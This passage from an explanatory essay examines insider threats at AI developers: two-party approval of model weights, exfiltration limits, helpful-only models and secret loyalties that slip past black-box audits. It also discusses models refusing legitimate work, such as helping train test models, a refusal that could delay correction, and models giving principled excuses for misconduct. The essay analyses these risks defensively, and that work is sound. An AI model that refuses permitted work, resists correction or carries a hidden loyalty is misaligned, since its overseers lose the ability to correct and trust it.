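| Opportunity | How many people can query, retrain or copy the model, how many can use versions with weaker filters, and which operations need more than one person's approval |

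The company would report every three months, and within 14 days if a change undermined its earlier argument that the model was safe to use. It would send the part about staff to the regulator in a confidential annex, since a description of the defences would help an insider plan around them. Outside researchers could not check the company's account, so the scheme relies on a regulator with enough expertise to do so.

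Delaney and colleagues treat a low number of flagged employees as evidence of safety if the vetting is thorough, but a company that never looks for suspicious behaviour also flags nobody. The number of people who can copy the weights would be more informative, because cutting it from 2,000 to 20 leaves far fewer people in a position to steal them, whatever their motives.

### Two-party control over model weights

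Banerjee and Aarne recommend that no one person be able to put a model into service, change its training data or update the filters that screen the data. In the first case, an engineer might submit a request containing a hash of the new weights. A colleague outside her team examines the test results and signs an approval for that hash. A controller then calculates the hash of the file itself before releasing it:

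release the weights = engineer authorised AND second person approved AND hash of the file matches the approval

Without the last condition, the engineer could get approval for a harmless version and then swap in a different one. Banerjee and Aarne also propose that the company periodically check the running model against the approved hash, and record who approved the model and after what tests. This method does not work during training, because the weights change constantly and there is no fixed hash to check against. Banerjee and Aarne say that checking a model's integrity at this stage needs more research. Two-party control over finished weights therefore offers little protection against an insider who tampers with training.

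The same rule can apply to copying a model's weights. Delaney and colleagues also list limits on rates of use among the preventive measures a developer should report. A limit on outgoing data would give other people time to react, even if the second person is an accomplice. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the storage system can send out at most 1 megabyte a second, copying them takes about 23 days.

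Apart from collusion, the main weakness of two-person approval is that one person may outrank the other. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override security controls and can pass off unusual access as a business need. A chief executive who can dismiss the second approver may be able to force the approval. A company might also let an AI agent give the second approval to save time. Given the results of *Loyalty Capture*, it should at least make sure that the agent does not report to the first approver.

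### Should a model refuse its developer's own staff?

A corrupt insider who wanted to tamper with a model used to need skilled colleagues, any of whom might have reported her. With a capable model that does whatever she asks, she no longer needs them. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* therefore recommends that AI systems used in research and development refuse to help anyone bypass security or insert a secret loyalty (a hidden tendency to serve a particular person or group).

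Anthropic has adopted a broader form of this idea in Claude's constitution, which describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. In it, Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes the passage in which Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself".

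People who can retrain a model can remove its refusals, and they may not even need to if they have a version that never refuses. In AI Futures Project's fictional scenario *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a chief executive wants to plant secret loyalties but lacks the technical skill and dares not ask his engineers. He has an unmonitored helpful-only model, a kind that exists in reality, so the refusals in other versions don't stop him.

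An insider could also leave the refusals in place for everyone except herself. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that auditors who can only question a model may miss a secret loyalty that appears in narrow circumstances. The model would refuse every improper request in the tests, so people would trust it more than they should.

Another objection is that honest developers sometimes have to correct a mistaken goal that a model learned in training, and a model that treats changes to its values as an abuse of power may refuse the correction. A reader commenting on *Claude's new constitution* adds that a model allowed to use its own judgement can give a principled excuse for almost any misconduct. Some staff will accept the excuse, and the company may fail to recognise a warning.

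In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is its own goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. It wants them to follow a chain of command made up of its published rules and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. If models pursued the goal themselves, it argues, OpenAI would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. An article in Lawfare argues more generally that talk of Claude's good character obscures the fact that power lies with the corporation that builds and configures it.

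These arguments are partly about different insiders. A refusal can stop an employee or contractor who can use the model but not change it. It does much less against someone who controls the training, and it may do nothing against a company's leadership.

### Middle courses

One compromise is for a model to decline a task without resisting correction. Claude's constitution takes this approach. It lets Claude decline a task but gives high priority to not undermining Anthropic's legitimate decisions to retrain the model or shut it down. If an employee without access to training asks Claude to build a hidden loyalty into the next model and Claude declines, he has to find a human accomplice. An employee with access can retrain Claude first, but this takes time and computing power and may leave records.

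The compromise becomes harder to maintain as models do more of the research. If engineers depend on a model to write the training program for its successor, declining to write it could delay a correction as effectively as resisting one. Much also depends on whether a request is "legitimate", which a model usually has to judge from text alone. A corrupt insider can describe her request as authorised, and an outsider can try to make an honest request look corrupt.

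A short list of forbidden tasks, such as Forethought's, would be easier to test than a general duty to oppose illegitimate power. But honest staff sometimes need to do tasks on the list. Delaney and colleagues, for example, describe how developers deliberately train misaligned models to test whether their monitoring detects them. If the ordinary model refuses to help, researchers will turn to a helpful-only version, much as machine operators bypass a safety guard that blocks their work. The list therefore needs exceptions. A second person should approve each one, and a program outside the model should verify the approval.

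A developer can also restrict who can use the versions that never refuse. If only 50 of its 5,000 employees can use them, the ordinary version's refusals still apply to the other 99 per cent. Logging every use and requiring a colleague's approval would give some protection against the 50. Neither measure would stop a chief executive who can have the log switched off. Stopping the chief executive would require an overseer he or she cannot dismiss, such as a regulator with its own copy of the log.

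Secret loyalties require a different remedy, because the insider has already got past the refusals. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that public scrutiny may be able to deal with loyalties written into a published document, but that secret ones need technical defences. It also argues that investigators have something to look for, because a secret loyalty has to favour somebody in particular. Banerjee and Aarne report that examining the weights can often reveal tampering that questioning the model would miss. An outside auditor needs access to the weights to do this, so the developer has to vet the auditor as another insider.

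All these arrangements depend on who may change the rules. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, observes that the constitution does not say who is in charge of amending it or who must approve a change. Someone with that power could delete the passage about refusing Anthropic, and later models might be trained without it. *Claude's Constitution* acknowledges that training may not produce the behaviour it describes, so Anthropic needs to be able to revise both the training and the document. Mowshowitz thinks it is too early to make amendments difficult. Anthropic could still require several people to sign each change, and could publish each change promptly. It would remain free to correct mistakes, but one person would find it harder to remove a safeguard unnoticed.
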